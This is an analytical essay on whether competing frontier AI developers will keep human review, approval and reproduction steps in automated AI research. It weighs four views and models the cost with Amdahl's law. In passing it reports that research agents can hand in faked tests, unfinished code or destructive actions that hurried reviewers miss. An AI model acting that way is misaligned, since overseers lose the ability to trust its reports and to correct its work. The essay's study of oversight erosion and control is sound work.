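# Will AI developers keep human judgment in automated research when they compete?

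## Human judgment steps in automated AI research, and why competition bears on them

AI research automation means using AI systems to do part of the work of building better AI systems. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the most capable level, now give their own models much of the programming and a growing share of the experiments. People at these companies still make some of the decisions. A judgment step is a point in the work where a person has to understand what has happened so far and decide what happens next, or practise doing so. Judgment steps take time, and a rival may skip them to save it.

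Taken far enough, automating AI research would remove people from it altogether. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from the company behind the Claude models, describes an AI system that could design and develop its own successor, known as recursive self-improvement. Nobody has built such a system. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on 30 November 2026 that models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding but could become able to "in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wants something close to this by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026),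 a September report on the company's own use of AI agents, adds that the automated researcher should work under human supervision, a requirement that leaves open how much the supervisor would have to understand.

### One experiment, from idea to training recipe

A training recipe specifies which data a model learns from and in what order, the settings of the learning procedure, and the later rounds of training that shape the model's behaviour. Developers improve the recipe by trying a change on a small model, then on a larger one, and keeping what works. For example, a researcher might suspect that a model would reason better if its mathematics texts came near the end of training instead of being spread evenly throughout.

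Before an experiment can run, someone has to choose which question to test first. At OpenAI, people have mostly made that choice. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), a Spanish-language account of the company's November report, describes how researchers there traced the main ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the staff who worked on pretraining (the first and largest phase of training) credited people with every core idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, some of them described working ideas out in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later-stage training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

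The next step is allocating compute, meaning time on the specialised chips that train models. A trial on a small model uses few chips, but a trial on a larger one takes chips away from colleagues, so somebody has to weigh the idea against theirs. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists compute allocation as one of a research scientist's tasks, along with prioritising ideas and interpreting unexpected results. The person who approves the run can also ask what outcome would count as failure, which is much easier to answer honestly before the results arrive.

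A coding agent then writes the program that reorders the data. Suppose it makes the small mistake of copying the mathematics texts to the end without deleting the originals, so the model trains on each of them twice. A reader who knows the purpose of the experiment might spot the duplicates within minutes, but one who only checks that the program runs would miss them, because it runs without crashing. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to the codebase before it is merged. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of them in advance. That is useful, because very good engineers had missed these bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed about two thirds of them.

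The agent launches the run and watches it for signs of failure. People have the least to decide at this step, but agents are still better at some parts of it than others. OpenAI followed its September report with a second one on 18 November under the same main title. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put agents' unassisted success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 35% for launching them.

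The small model scores better in mathematics, but you can't tell from the scores alone whether the new order or the extra copies helped. Someone who hadn't read the code wouldn't know to ask, and would quite possibly write up a success.

Anthropic tested how well models make this kind of call. It collected 129 moments from real working sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, gave various Claude models only the work up to that point, and had them propose the next step. A separate Claude, with access to the rest of the session, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 had the better idea 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did 64% of the time. As Anthropic acknowledges, it deliberately chose moments where the researcher did badly, which makes the models look better. On 127 other moments, where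 the researcher's next move was already strong, the models had the better idea only about 20% of the time. These results suggest that an AI second opinion would be valuable to a researcher who is going wrong, but they give much less reason to let the model decide alone.

Finally, someone approves the new ordering and it enters the training recipe. Every later model the company trains with that recipe inherits the ordering, along with the duplicate texts if nobody noticed them. OpenAI said in September that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Those decisions come mostly at the start and end of the research process. Agents now do much of the work in between, which is where the mistake in this example happened.

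### Four kinds of judgment step

A human gate stops the work until a person approves it. For example, a particular researcher must approve the larger run before it starts. In a review, a person checks the plan, the code or the results for mistakes, and the work may continue in the meantime.

Independent reproduction requires more, because a second person or team must obtain the result again without relying on the first team's code or conclusions. In the mathematics example, a colleague who rewrote the reordering program from scratch would leave no stray copies behind. If the gain then disappeared, the two of them would have to find out why.

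Unaided practice means doing a task without AI help, such as tracking down a fault in a training run by hand. It is meant to keep researchers able to judge such work when an agent does it, not to check the current experiment. The worry is deskilling, the loss of an ability after a machine has taken over the task. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that researchers with less hands-on involvement could lose the ground-level knowledge of systems and code that they need to identify errors.

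AI systems can already do something like reproduction. In CORE-Bench, a standard test, a model reruns a published paper's code on its data and checks whether the same results come out. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had reached the test's practical ceiling fifteen months later. But rerunning the original code would reproduce the duplicated mathematics texts along with everything else. The check is useful for confirming that the reported numbers came from the program, but it can pass without anyone understanding the work.

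The same problem can undermine a step that a person does carry out. Two reviewers might each receive the reordering program along with an AI-written summary of it. One spends an afternoon working out what happens to each batch of data. The other reads the summary, finds it sensible and approves the program within a minute. The company's log would hold the same entry for both. The second reviewer is rubber-stamping, which means approving work without understanding it, so that the step exists only in form.

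Chan and colleagues build this distinction into their definition of oversight, which requires someone to both understand the research process and exercise informed control over it. Clicking "approve" does not by itself make a person's control informed. They also separate the capacity for oversight from the oversight a company achieves, because a company with plenty of experts and good monitoring tools may still skip the work to save money or through negligence. They note that little data exists on how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI systems. An outsider therefore learns rather little from a developer's assurance that a human approves every change.

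The volume of work makes the one-minute approval tempting. Infobae reports that in October 2026 each OpenAI researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day, eleven times the May figure, and that at peak times two thirds of the researchers had four or more agents running at once. A researcher with that much output to review can't read all of it as carefully as the first reviewer did. At Anthropic, human code review has already become a bottleneck.

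### How much of the research AI already does

Almost every figure on this subject comes from a company measuring itself. Toner and colleagues say the public evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". The two companies with the most detailed numbers also sell the agents whose usefulness they are measuring. To their credit, they have also published some awkward caveats.

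As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before the company released a preview of its coding agent in February 2025. That figure counts lines that reached production, and Anthropic considers it conservative. Its leaders have publicly given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Neither figure measures how much of the code a person specified or read.

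Another Anthropic figure is a more direct measure of how much help Claude needs. Anthropic reports that in May 2026, Claude succeeded without needing correction in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what a solution would look like. That was up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged which sessions succeeded, and a person had still set each task.

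OpenAI measures how often agents finish a research task on their own, sorting the tasks by how long they would take a person. In October 2026 the estimated rate was 46% for tasks of two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours it was 35%, up from 13%. According to Infobae, the company warned that some of the rise may reflect a change in which tasks researchers hand over. As researchers learn what agents do well, they will hand over more of those tasks, and the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same.

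The type of work also makes a large difference. OpenAI found that the agents managed only 25% on code for inference systems, the software that runs a trained model. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, drawing on the September report, similarly notes that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention, and that high-level planning made up only a small part of what the agents did.

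METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has provided an outside check of sorts. It agreed with Anthropic in October 2026 to assess the company's models and safety practices, and in November it published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, The Straits Times reports. Anthropic's own figures are higher. By its count, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and in a March survey the median member of its research staff estimated a fourfold gain in output. The three numbers measure different things, and Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. A near-doubling of the pace of progress is still a very large effect, though much smaller than one would expect from the code counts.

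### The competitors, and what a delay costs

Besides Anthropic and OpenAI, the main American contenders include Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI. Google has also automated some of its work. AI generates half of its new code, by the company's own 2026 figure, and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, predicted in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away", as Chan and colleagues recount.

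A developer that is ahead can choose to give up some of its lead to be more cautious. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote in November that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead to act in line with its mission. He runs the company, so he has an interest in making this claim. Release dates give a rough sense of how much a delay matters. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so a rival that loses two or three months may fall another release behind.

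At that pace, small delays can add up. Suppose that signing off a change to the training recipe takes two days, and that thirty changes must be approved in sequence because each builds on the last. The sign-offs then add sixty days, roughly the gap between those two OpenAI releases. If all thirty sign-offs can happen at the same time, they add two days. Real research falls somewhere in between, but a manager who sees a rival catching up will be inclined to assume the delay is sixty days.

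Researchers highly value the speed that agents give them. OpenAI reports that its researchers would give up a median of 30% of their team's compute to keep their coding agents for three months or, in answer to a separate question, 40% of its headcount. Toner and colleagues expect competitive pressure to make developers automate their workflows as fast as they can, even when the developers dislike the resulting loss of human understanding.

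Amodei (2026) partly agrees, warning in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom. But he thinks competition can also encourage responsible practices. When a recruit picks Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This requires a practice that recruits can see from outside, such as a published safety policy. It is much harder for outsiders to know whether a reviewer spent an afternoon or a minute on the reordering program.

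A human judgment step delays research immediately, because the next experiment waits while someone reviews the work. Some of the benefit returns to the same team within weeks, because they don't spend a month building on a false result. Some arrives only years later, if the company still employs people who can tell when an agent has gone wrong. The rest goes to the public and even to rivals, who are safer when a developer understands what it is building. It is unclear how much of this review a developer will keep doing while its rivals keep working.

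## Four answers to whether the steps will last

People have given four main answers. The self-interest view is that developers will keep the steps that rely on human judgment because the benefits to developers outweigh the drawbacks. The erosion view is that competition will remove these steps or reduce them to formalities, even at companies that value them. The replacement view is that AI review should replace human steps as AI becomes better than people at checking the work. The common-rules view is that the steps will last only if the same rules bind every serious competitor. Several of the people below hold more than one view.

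### The self-interest view

A flaw in a trained model is expensive to remove because the developer has to train the model again, and sometimes nobody can detect the flaw. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) make this point about research errors in general in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, and it clearly applies to the duplicated mathematics texts. They add that researchers who don't read an agent's output carefully can miss unfinished programs, faked tests and destructive actions. Researchers can also miss their own mistakes. A researcher who forgets to give the agent some context may get back a correct solution to the wrong problem, and an AI reviewer working from the same instructions would probably pass it.

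The argument assumes that undetected errors waste a developer's compute and time and sometimes cause a public incident, that people who understand the work catch errors that would otherwise get through, and that the company that saves time by skipping a check is also the one harmed when the error surfaces. If all three assumptions hold, a developer that only wants to win still has a reason to keep human judgment in its research.

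Suppose that checking the reordering program takes two days and that a false result would set the team back a month. The check then saves time on average if it catches such a mistake more than about once in fifteen tries. That rate is fairly easy to reach for a new program that nobody has read, but hard to reach for the two-hundredth small change to a program that works.

Bodkin and colleagues use the self-interest argument to defend their proposal for comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to independent auditors without AI help. They expect developers to feel pressure to weaken these audits to stay ahead. But they think leaders also want to keep understanding the work, which creates "countervailing competitive pressures to perform and invest in comprehension audits". They make this claim in a single sentence, without data on how much leaders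 would give up for that understanding. They also point out that OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access, which suggests that caution sometimes helps developers compete. They acknowledge that neither promise includes testing whether staff understand their own work.

Some developers say they want to keep people involved. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote in a June 2026 company post that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. They expect human roles such as setting directions and applying judgment to become more important as AI systems improve. If they are right, good judgment will be the scarce resource in research, and a company would be foolish to let its researchers lose it.

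Anthropic is less sure that this will last. It says people have the advantage "for now" in research taste, which includes choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends, but that taste might be one more ability that AI systems lack for a while and then acquire. A developer that lets people decide only because they decide better would have no reason to continue once they no longer did.

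A more immediate problem is that a manager can see the two days a check takes but not the false result it prevents, so nobody can point to that result when the next deadline comes.

### The erosion view

A company can lose human judgment through a series of changes that are each sensible at the time, without anyone choosing to give it up. Suppose the team with the mathematics texts stops requiring sign-off for small trials, because a failed one does little harm. Some months later, its reviewers start reading the agent's summaries instead of the code, because the summaries have always matched it. Then the team lets agents start larger runs within a fixed budget, so that the chips don't sit idle overnight. The person who approves the final training recipe can still veto it, but none of the colleagues she could ask has read the code.

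The fullest version of this argument is in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026). They divide AI research into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions, and they expect developers to hand all three to agents. Their main reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process you don't speed up limit what you gain from speeding up the rest.

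For example, suppose a project takes 100 hours, with agents working 80 and people 20. Halving the human part saves 10 hours, or 10% of the total. If faster agents finish their part in 8 hours, the project takes 28 hours. People work as fast as before, so halving their part still saves 10 hours. But that is now more than a third of the total, which makes cutting human work over three times as valuable.

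Pistillo and colleagues think the temptation is greatest when an early lead could become permanent, as some developers expect once models help build their successors. Reviewers who can't keep up can then either rubber-stamp the work or pass the review to more agents, and either way no person has understood it. The argument is that human steps cause relatively more delay as everything around them speeds up, that developers who keep them lose ground to rivals, and that a faster substitute is always available, so the steps disappear one at a time.

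The handoff to AI has gone least far with decisions, and Pistillo and colleagues agree that people still make the most consequential ones. But they say frontier developers expect to complete the handoff in 2027 or 2028, leaving no human direction or authorisation. That claim seems too strong for OpenAI at least, whose target for March 2028 is an automated researcher under human supervision.

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates how far human reading could fall behind the output of AI agents. Ten thousand agents that each produce a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) per second would produce about a trillion tokens per day. A thousand researchers reading 250 words per minute for 40 hours a week would average about 100 million words per day. The agents would therefore write roughly ten thousand times as much as the researchers could read. Lermen calculates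 that this ratio will reach about a million by 2030 if the number of agents grows in line with the world's computing capacity.

This is a rough estimate, and it compares people with a standard that no organisation has ever met, since nobody reads everything their human colleagues think and type either. To judge the mathematics experiment, a reviewer needs only the program, the settings and the results, which are a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. But somebody has to pick out that fraction. Lermen expects an AI system to do it, so the reviewer's understanding would depend on what that system passed on. He also doubts that people would check carefully even if they had the time. People who watch a competent automated process tend to stop double-checking it after the first few rounds of good results.

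Some researchers already describe this happening to them. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, wrote that people are becoming less able and less willing to take "true ownership" of model-driven research. He said he barely looks at raw code himself.

Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the research process needs and how much it gets. Automation can increase the need for oversight, because agents produce more work to check and each decision matters more if progress is faster. It can also reduce the oversight available, because a company may employ fewer researchers, who have less time and may struggle to follow results that rest on unfamiliar mathematics.

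Chan and colleagues also list ways in which automation could narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed logs of their work, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would never accept. More capable systems may make fewer errors. Researchers who no longer write routine code could spend the time on oversight, although Chan and colleagues note that these researchers might instead use it to make models more capable. Anyone who holds the erosion view has to show that the effects that widen the gap will outweigh those that narrow it, and Chan and colleagues don't claim to know that.

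OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from a lecture and giving its author's personal views, extends the argument to the whole economy. If human involvement only slows a business down, its managers have "a powerful incentive to take their hands off the wheel". Someone who holds the self-interest view would reply that human involvement does more than slow a business down, because a good reviewer also prevents serious mistakes.

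### The replacement view

Some people accept that human review is turning into rubber-stamping and conclude that companies should stop requiring it. Martin Monperrus, a researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, makes this case for software in *The End of Code Review* (2026). He argues that a person who reviews an agent's code gives no real assurance. The agent can write hundreds of lines of plausible, coherent code that contains subtle errors. The reviewer approves the code because it looks right, the tests pass and proper scrutiny would take too long. Faster agents also lengthen the queue, so each review becomes more hurried.

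Monperrus calls this arrangement, in which agents write and people must review, a "dead end". In a shorter essay, he extends the argument to scientific papers, since an AI system can draft fifty in the hours a careful reader needs for one. His rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker".

Monperrus also argues that agents can serve every purpose of code review, of which he lists four: finding defects, keeping a consistent style, spreading knowledge among colleagues and keeping the team aware of how the code is changing. An agent can consult the whole file, its history and its tests at once, then repair what it finds and rerun the tests at any hour. He concludes that an independent agent should review what another agent wrote, and that people should step in when the agents report uncertainty or a change crosses a set risk threshold.

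Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new choices of architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must bear legal responsibility. In AI research, changing a frontier model's training recipe or deciding to deploy the model could easily count as high-risk. A developer could therefore follow his advice, abolish mandatory review of ordinary code, and still require human approval for its largest decisions.

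One team at OpenAI already works roughly this way on a software product. OpenAI says in *Harness engineering* that people may review the team's code changes but don't have to. Codex reviews its own changes, requests reviews from other agents and revises until they all approve. Others would go further. Bodkin and colleagues cite a research agenda by Lu and colleagues that aims to automate AI research without human inspection, and a startup called Recursive that openly pursues self-improving AI. Both acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make this safe.

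Monperrus presents no new study. Much of his evidence that agents are ready comes from SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs where a fix counts as working if it passes the project's own tests. Research often has no such test. An AI reviewer might well have noticed the duplicated mathematics texts, but the team could not have learned from any existing test suite whether the new order or the extra copies had raised the score.

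His evidence on human reviewers is also awkward for his conclusion. He cites research at Microsoft which found that code review rarely catches deep errors and is valuable mainly because it spreads knowledge and keeps code maintainable. If so, AI reviewers would take over catching deep errors, which people did badly, but someone would still have to spread knowledge and keep the code maintainable. Monperrus replies that agents can write better explanations than a busy colleague would. But an explanation helps only if somebody reads it, and under his scheme nobody has to. He concedes that teams could lose the informal conversations through which people learn from each other, and suggests pair programming and mentoring to make up for it.

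He also raises the objection that a model may overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes. To catch more defects, he recommends using several independent reviewing agents, perhaps built on different models, and requiring them to agree. This would be harder for a frontier developer than for most companies, because it would have to either show its secret training recipe to a rival's model or rely on models that are related to the model whose work is under review or weaker than it.

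The objection is more serious when the work under review is safety research. Lermen points out that a reliable AI overseer is one of the things that alignment research (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) is trying to produce. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues published by the UK AI Security Institute, argues that alignment research includes many vague tasks that are hard to supervise, so automating it could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Reviewing agents would have to judge those same tasks.

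Armin Ronacher's *The Final Bottleneck* (2026) is a programmer's essay about the same pile-up of unreviewed code. Ronacher agrees that machines should review whatever machines write. But he thinks machines can't be accountable for what they ship, so people still have to understand it. If work arrives faster than people can handle it, the queue grows until the system fails, so he proposes letting less work in. His example is Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes proposed changes unless they come from trusted contributors.

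Accountability by itself would not preserve a judgment step, since a company can always find someone to sign. Bodkin and colleagues discuss this danger using Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone", for a person who is blamed for a system they could neither understand nor control. Ronacher's demand is stricter because he wants the person who answers for the code to understand it. He admits he doesn't know what happens if the flow keeps speeding up. An open-source project can close its queue for a few weeks and lose little, but a frontier developer that lets in less work does less research than its agents could, while its rivals carry on.

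### The common-rules view

OpenAI says it has felt this pressure. In September 2026 it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it later said in *People must remain in control of the future* came "at a real competitive cost". It also says that it increasingly has to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. It wants shared standards so that companies don't fall behind for being more careful.

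Anthropic argues that one developer could pause immediately, but that this would accomplish much less than a joint pause because it would mainly change who is in front. If the least cautious developers caught up, everyone could end up less safe. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too, in a way that outsiders could verify.

Both companies are writing about slowing the development of whole models, but the same reasoning applies to judgment steps such as reading a program before approving it. These steps take time, and some of the benefit goes to others. A developer that keeps them when a rival doesn't may fall behind that rival, and it can't see whether its rivals are keeping them. If a rule required every developer to keep the steps, and each could confirm that the others complied, none would fall behind by obeying. On this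 view, even a company that sincerely wants to keep human judgment needs assurance that its competitors will do the same.

Assurance would be hard to get. Anthropic thinks a meaningful pause would require well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. It notes that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a developer who secretly continued could take the lead. It would be even easier to hide that researchers had skipped an afternoon of reading, because this wouldn't show up in a company's power consumption.

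The standards OpenAI proposes also wouldn't directly require anyone to understand the research. They would set a series of capability thresholds, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. To go beyond the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it can still monitor its models. It might be able to do that without employing anyone who understands its training recipe. The thresholds could still help indirectly, because if every developer has to stop at the same one, each gains less by skipping reviews to get there two months early.

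OpenAI and Anthropic are both among the leading AI developers, and a rule that slows everyone tends to protect whoever is ahead. That is a good reason to read the details of their proposals with suspicion, but the argument would be just as strong if a company further behind made it.

Pachocki treats voluntary restraint as an interim measure until there are common rules. In a September 2026 post quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*, he says he expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will be commonplace "until shared safety bars are established". Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (2026) reports that he also thinks companies' own safety frameworks could eventually need to become widely mandated standards. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* covers another OpenAI post,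 which calls for international standards partly to solve collective action problems, where any party that cooperates alone does worse.

Bodkin and colleagues also give this answer. In the paragraph where they appeal to leaders' self-interest, they say that external mandates on competing developers would be the strongest protection against the weakening of audits.

### Where the views part

Speed matters to all four views, but in different ways. The erosion view depends on human steps causing delays that matter more as agents get faster. The self-interest view can hold despite a long delay if the errors avoided would have hurt the developer more. A step that nothing else waits for doesn't threaten either view, so the, relevant measure is how long the next experiment has to wait, rather than the total hours people spend on review.

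The views also differ on what the steps are supposed to preserve. If an AI reviewer caught every bug a human would catch, and more, Monperrus would let it approve most changes alone. Bodkin and colleagues would still want the responsible people to understand the work, unless the developer had a strong safety case, meaning a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe without that understanding. The disagreement is partly about the burden of proof. Monperrus thinks the drawbacks of mandatory human review of routine changes already outweigh its benefits, while Bodkin and colleagues want proof that AI review is adequate before anyone relies on it.

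The self-interest view works best for checks that quickly benefit the team that makes them, and much less well for unaided practice, which takes longer to bring benefits. Even a rational developer could do far too little if most of the benefit goes to the public.

Pachocki's and Anthropic's views on voluntary restraint are more compatible than they sound. A slowdown by one company can give that company time to work on safety, as Pachocki hopes, without doing much about the wider race, which is Anthropic's point. But we can't infer much about judgment steps from either view, because a pause is one visible decision by a company's leaders, while careful review depends on thousands of small decisions by busy people. A company that can pause occasionally may still be unable to make all of those people read the code.

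Finally, people disagree about whether a rule can require real judgment or only its appearance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer et al., 2025) notes that the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear, although international scientists have proposed such approval as a red line for AI systems that improve themselves. A rule that requires a signature is easy to enforce, but people can sign without thinking. In a survey that Bodkin and colleagues cite, one AI researcher said of red lines on automated research that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the underlying risk.

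Pistillo and colleagues are more hopeful. They propose that developers plant deliberate flaws in agents' work and measure how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. For the largest decisions, developers would plant flawed proposals and count how often the responsible person overrides them. American airport security already does something similar by projecting fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray images. The reviewer who approves the reordering program in a minute would do badly on such a test, whatever was recorded in the log. People may well be more careful when they suspect a test, as Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge, so the results would probably overstate how careful reviewers usually are. Pistillo and colleagues know of no developer that has published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

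### Which views can be true together

The self-interest and erosion views can each be right about different steps. A developer might keep checking expensive training runs because a failed one hurts it within weeks, but let unaided practice lapse because deskilling takes years to show. The two views can't both be right about the same step under the same conditions, because either the step benefits the developer enough to keep despite the competition, or the competition makes it too burdensome to keep.

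The common-rules view proposes a remedy for the problem that the erosion view describes. A person can accept that the problem exists but doubt the remedy, especially if they think rules will only produce better paperwork. Common rules also have little point if self-interest is enough, because developers don't need a rule to make them keep a step that benefits them.

Erosion and replacement lead to similar forecasts. In both cases people stop reading most of the code, and an outsider who only saw the review logs might struggle to tell which was happening. The difference is whether the AI reviewers are good enough. If they are, the company has improved its checking, but otherwise it has lost its human check and may not find out for some time.

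A milder version of the replacement view is compatible with the other answers. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on the software author Martin Fowler's website about the OpenAI team's work, suggests that a good system should direct human input to where it matters most, without necessarily trying to eliminate it. A developer could do this out of self-interest, and a common rule could protect the few decisions left to people. The danger is that developers will count fewer and fewer decisions as important as deadlines approach, which is how the erosion view says the steps disappear.

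The strong form of the replacement view conflicts with any rule that requires human steps everywhere. If AI were the better check at every stage, such a rule would make all developers slower and possibly less safe. But if AI weren't better, a developer that dropped its human steps would be trusting its most important work to checks that nobody had shown to be reliable.

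## How much research speed the human steps cost

Pistillo and colleagues use Amdahl's law to predict that developers will drop human steps. The same law can help estimate how much speed a developer loses by keeping them. It comes from computer design, where engineers can share out some parts of a calculation among many processors but have to run other parts in order. Let p be the share of the original time that they can speed up, and let s be how many times faster that share becomes. Then:

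overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If the steps that take up a fraction p of research time become s times faster, the remaining steps, which take up 1 − p, are as slow as before, however large s gets. If p is 0.8, those remaining steps still take a fifth of the original time, so the whole process can never become more than five times faster.

### A 100-hour project

In the earlier example of a 100-hour project, agents speed up the 80 hours of execution (writing code, running experiments and collecting results) tenfold, and people still spend 20 hours on judgment. The project then takes 28 hours instead of 100, which is 3.6 times faster, and judgment's share of the time rises from 20% to 71%. If the team drops judgment, the project takes 8 hours, which is 12.5 times faster than the original.

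| How the team works | Execution | Judgment | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 80 hours | 20 hours | 100 hours | 1 |
| With AI, judging every project | 8 hours | 20 hours | 28 hours | 3.6 |
| With AI, judging one project in ten | 8 hours | 2 hours on average | 10 hours | 10 |
| With AI, judging no projects | 8 hours | 0 hours | 8 hours | 12.5 |

Before AI, a team that skipped human judgment would have been 1.25 times as fast as a rival that kept it. With agents, it is 3.5 times as fast. If execution became 100 times as fast as it was before AI, the team that kept human judgment would need 20.8 hours and the team that skipped it would need 0.8, so the second team would be 26 times as fast.

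Checking one project in ten recovers most of the lost speed, but a mistake like the duplicated mathematics texts then has a nine in ten chance of being in a project nobody checked. Sampling works better for mistakes that agents repeat, because the team will soon find one, than for a single decision about the next frontier model's training recipe.

The illustration probably exaggerates what agents can do, because writing a program faster doesn't shorten the training run on the chips. Suppose 40 of the 80 hours of execution are training time, and only the other 40 hours become ten times faster. The project then takes 64 hours with judgment and 44 without. Skipping judgment still makes the team about 1.45 times as fast, which is a large gain but much smaller than the 3.5 times in the illustration.

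### When a human step costs little

These totals apply only if people and agents take turns. In practice many tasks overlap, and a delay slows a project only if it falls on the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines when the project finishes.

Suppose the larger run of the mathematics experiment needs its chips for six days, and a careful reading of the reordering program takes two. A team that reads first and trains afterwards needs eight days. A team that does both at once needs six, but if the reader finds the duplicated texts on the second day, the team has wasted two days of chip time and has to start again. That risk is reasonable for a small run but much worse for the run that trains the next frontier model.

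Independent reproduction can also overlap with other work if a colleague rewrites the program while the team tries its next idea. Unaided practice can overlap too, because experiments don't have to wait while someone tracks down a fault by hand. But both take up researchers' hours, and one afternoon every two weeks is 5% of a person's working time.

How much progress a company loses along with those hours depends on how many chips it has. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in AI software is proportional to

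(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Research needs both people to come up with ideas worth testing and chips to test them. In this model, a company makes about 3% less progress if all its researchers lose 5% of their hours, and about 6% less if they lose 10%. A gate that also leaves chips idle is worse, because losing 10% of both labour and compute reduces progress by 10%. Tadepalli presents the equation as only one way to model research, so these percentages are rough.

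If experiments are already waiting for chips, a person can review them in the meantime without delaying anything. Requiring human approval can therefore add almost no delay at a company that is short of compute, but a lot at one with chips to spare.

### When it costs a lot

Human approval slows research most when the work is a long series of short experiments and each one needs approval before it can start. Suppose an agent can run an experiment in 30 minutes and uses the result to choose the next one. Without approval steps, it runs 48 experiments a day. If a person has to approve each experiment and takes two hours to respond, it runs fewer than ten.

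Most of those two hours may not be spent on judgment. If the reviewer reads for ten minutes and is in meetings the rest of the time, a colleague who could respond at once would raise the number to 36 a day. Much of the delay from requiring human approval is time spent waiting for someone to be available. A request sent at six in the evening may wait fifteen hours for a ten-minute review, and a manager looking at the log might well mistake the wait for time spent on judgment.

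The team could also approve forty experiments as a batch, with a limit on compute and a list of results that would make the agent stop. A person would still choose the direction but would no longer see each result before the next experiment began.

In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. The score measured how much of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best performance each group recovered. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. People made their decisions before the agents started, so those decisions didn't delay any experiments. The result also didn't transfer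 cleanly to production-scale models, and a good score on the rubric couldn't have shown that.

Batching and overlapping work can keep agents busy while they wait for reviews, but they don't give reviewers more time. If each project needs 20 hours of human judgment, ten people working 40 hours a week can review 20 projects a week. Once agents produce that many, adding more agents only lengthens the queue. The developer then has to hire more reviewers, review each project less thoroughly or leave agents idle.

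### What people have measured

Anthropic calls the bottleneck in its human code review a sign of Amdahl's law. This is useful evidence because it comes from inside a frontier developer, but Anthropic gave no figures for how long code waits for review or how much research is held up. It also reported that its staff now have far more ideas, tools and initiatives than they can pursue, a bottleneck that faster code review wouldn't fix.

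Delaying a code merge doesn't always delay research, either. In April, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of software errors, which the engineer overseeing it thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic cites these fixes as an example of work that wouldn't have happened without Claude. Holding them for a week of review probably wouldn't have delayed the next model.

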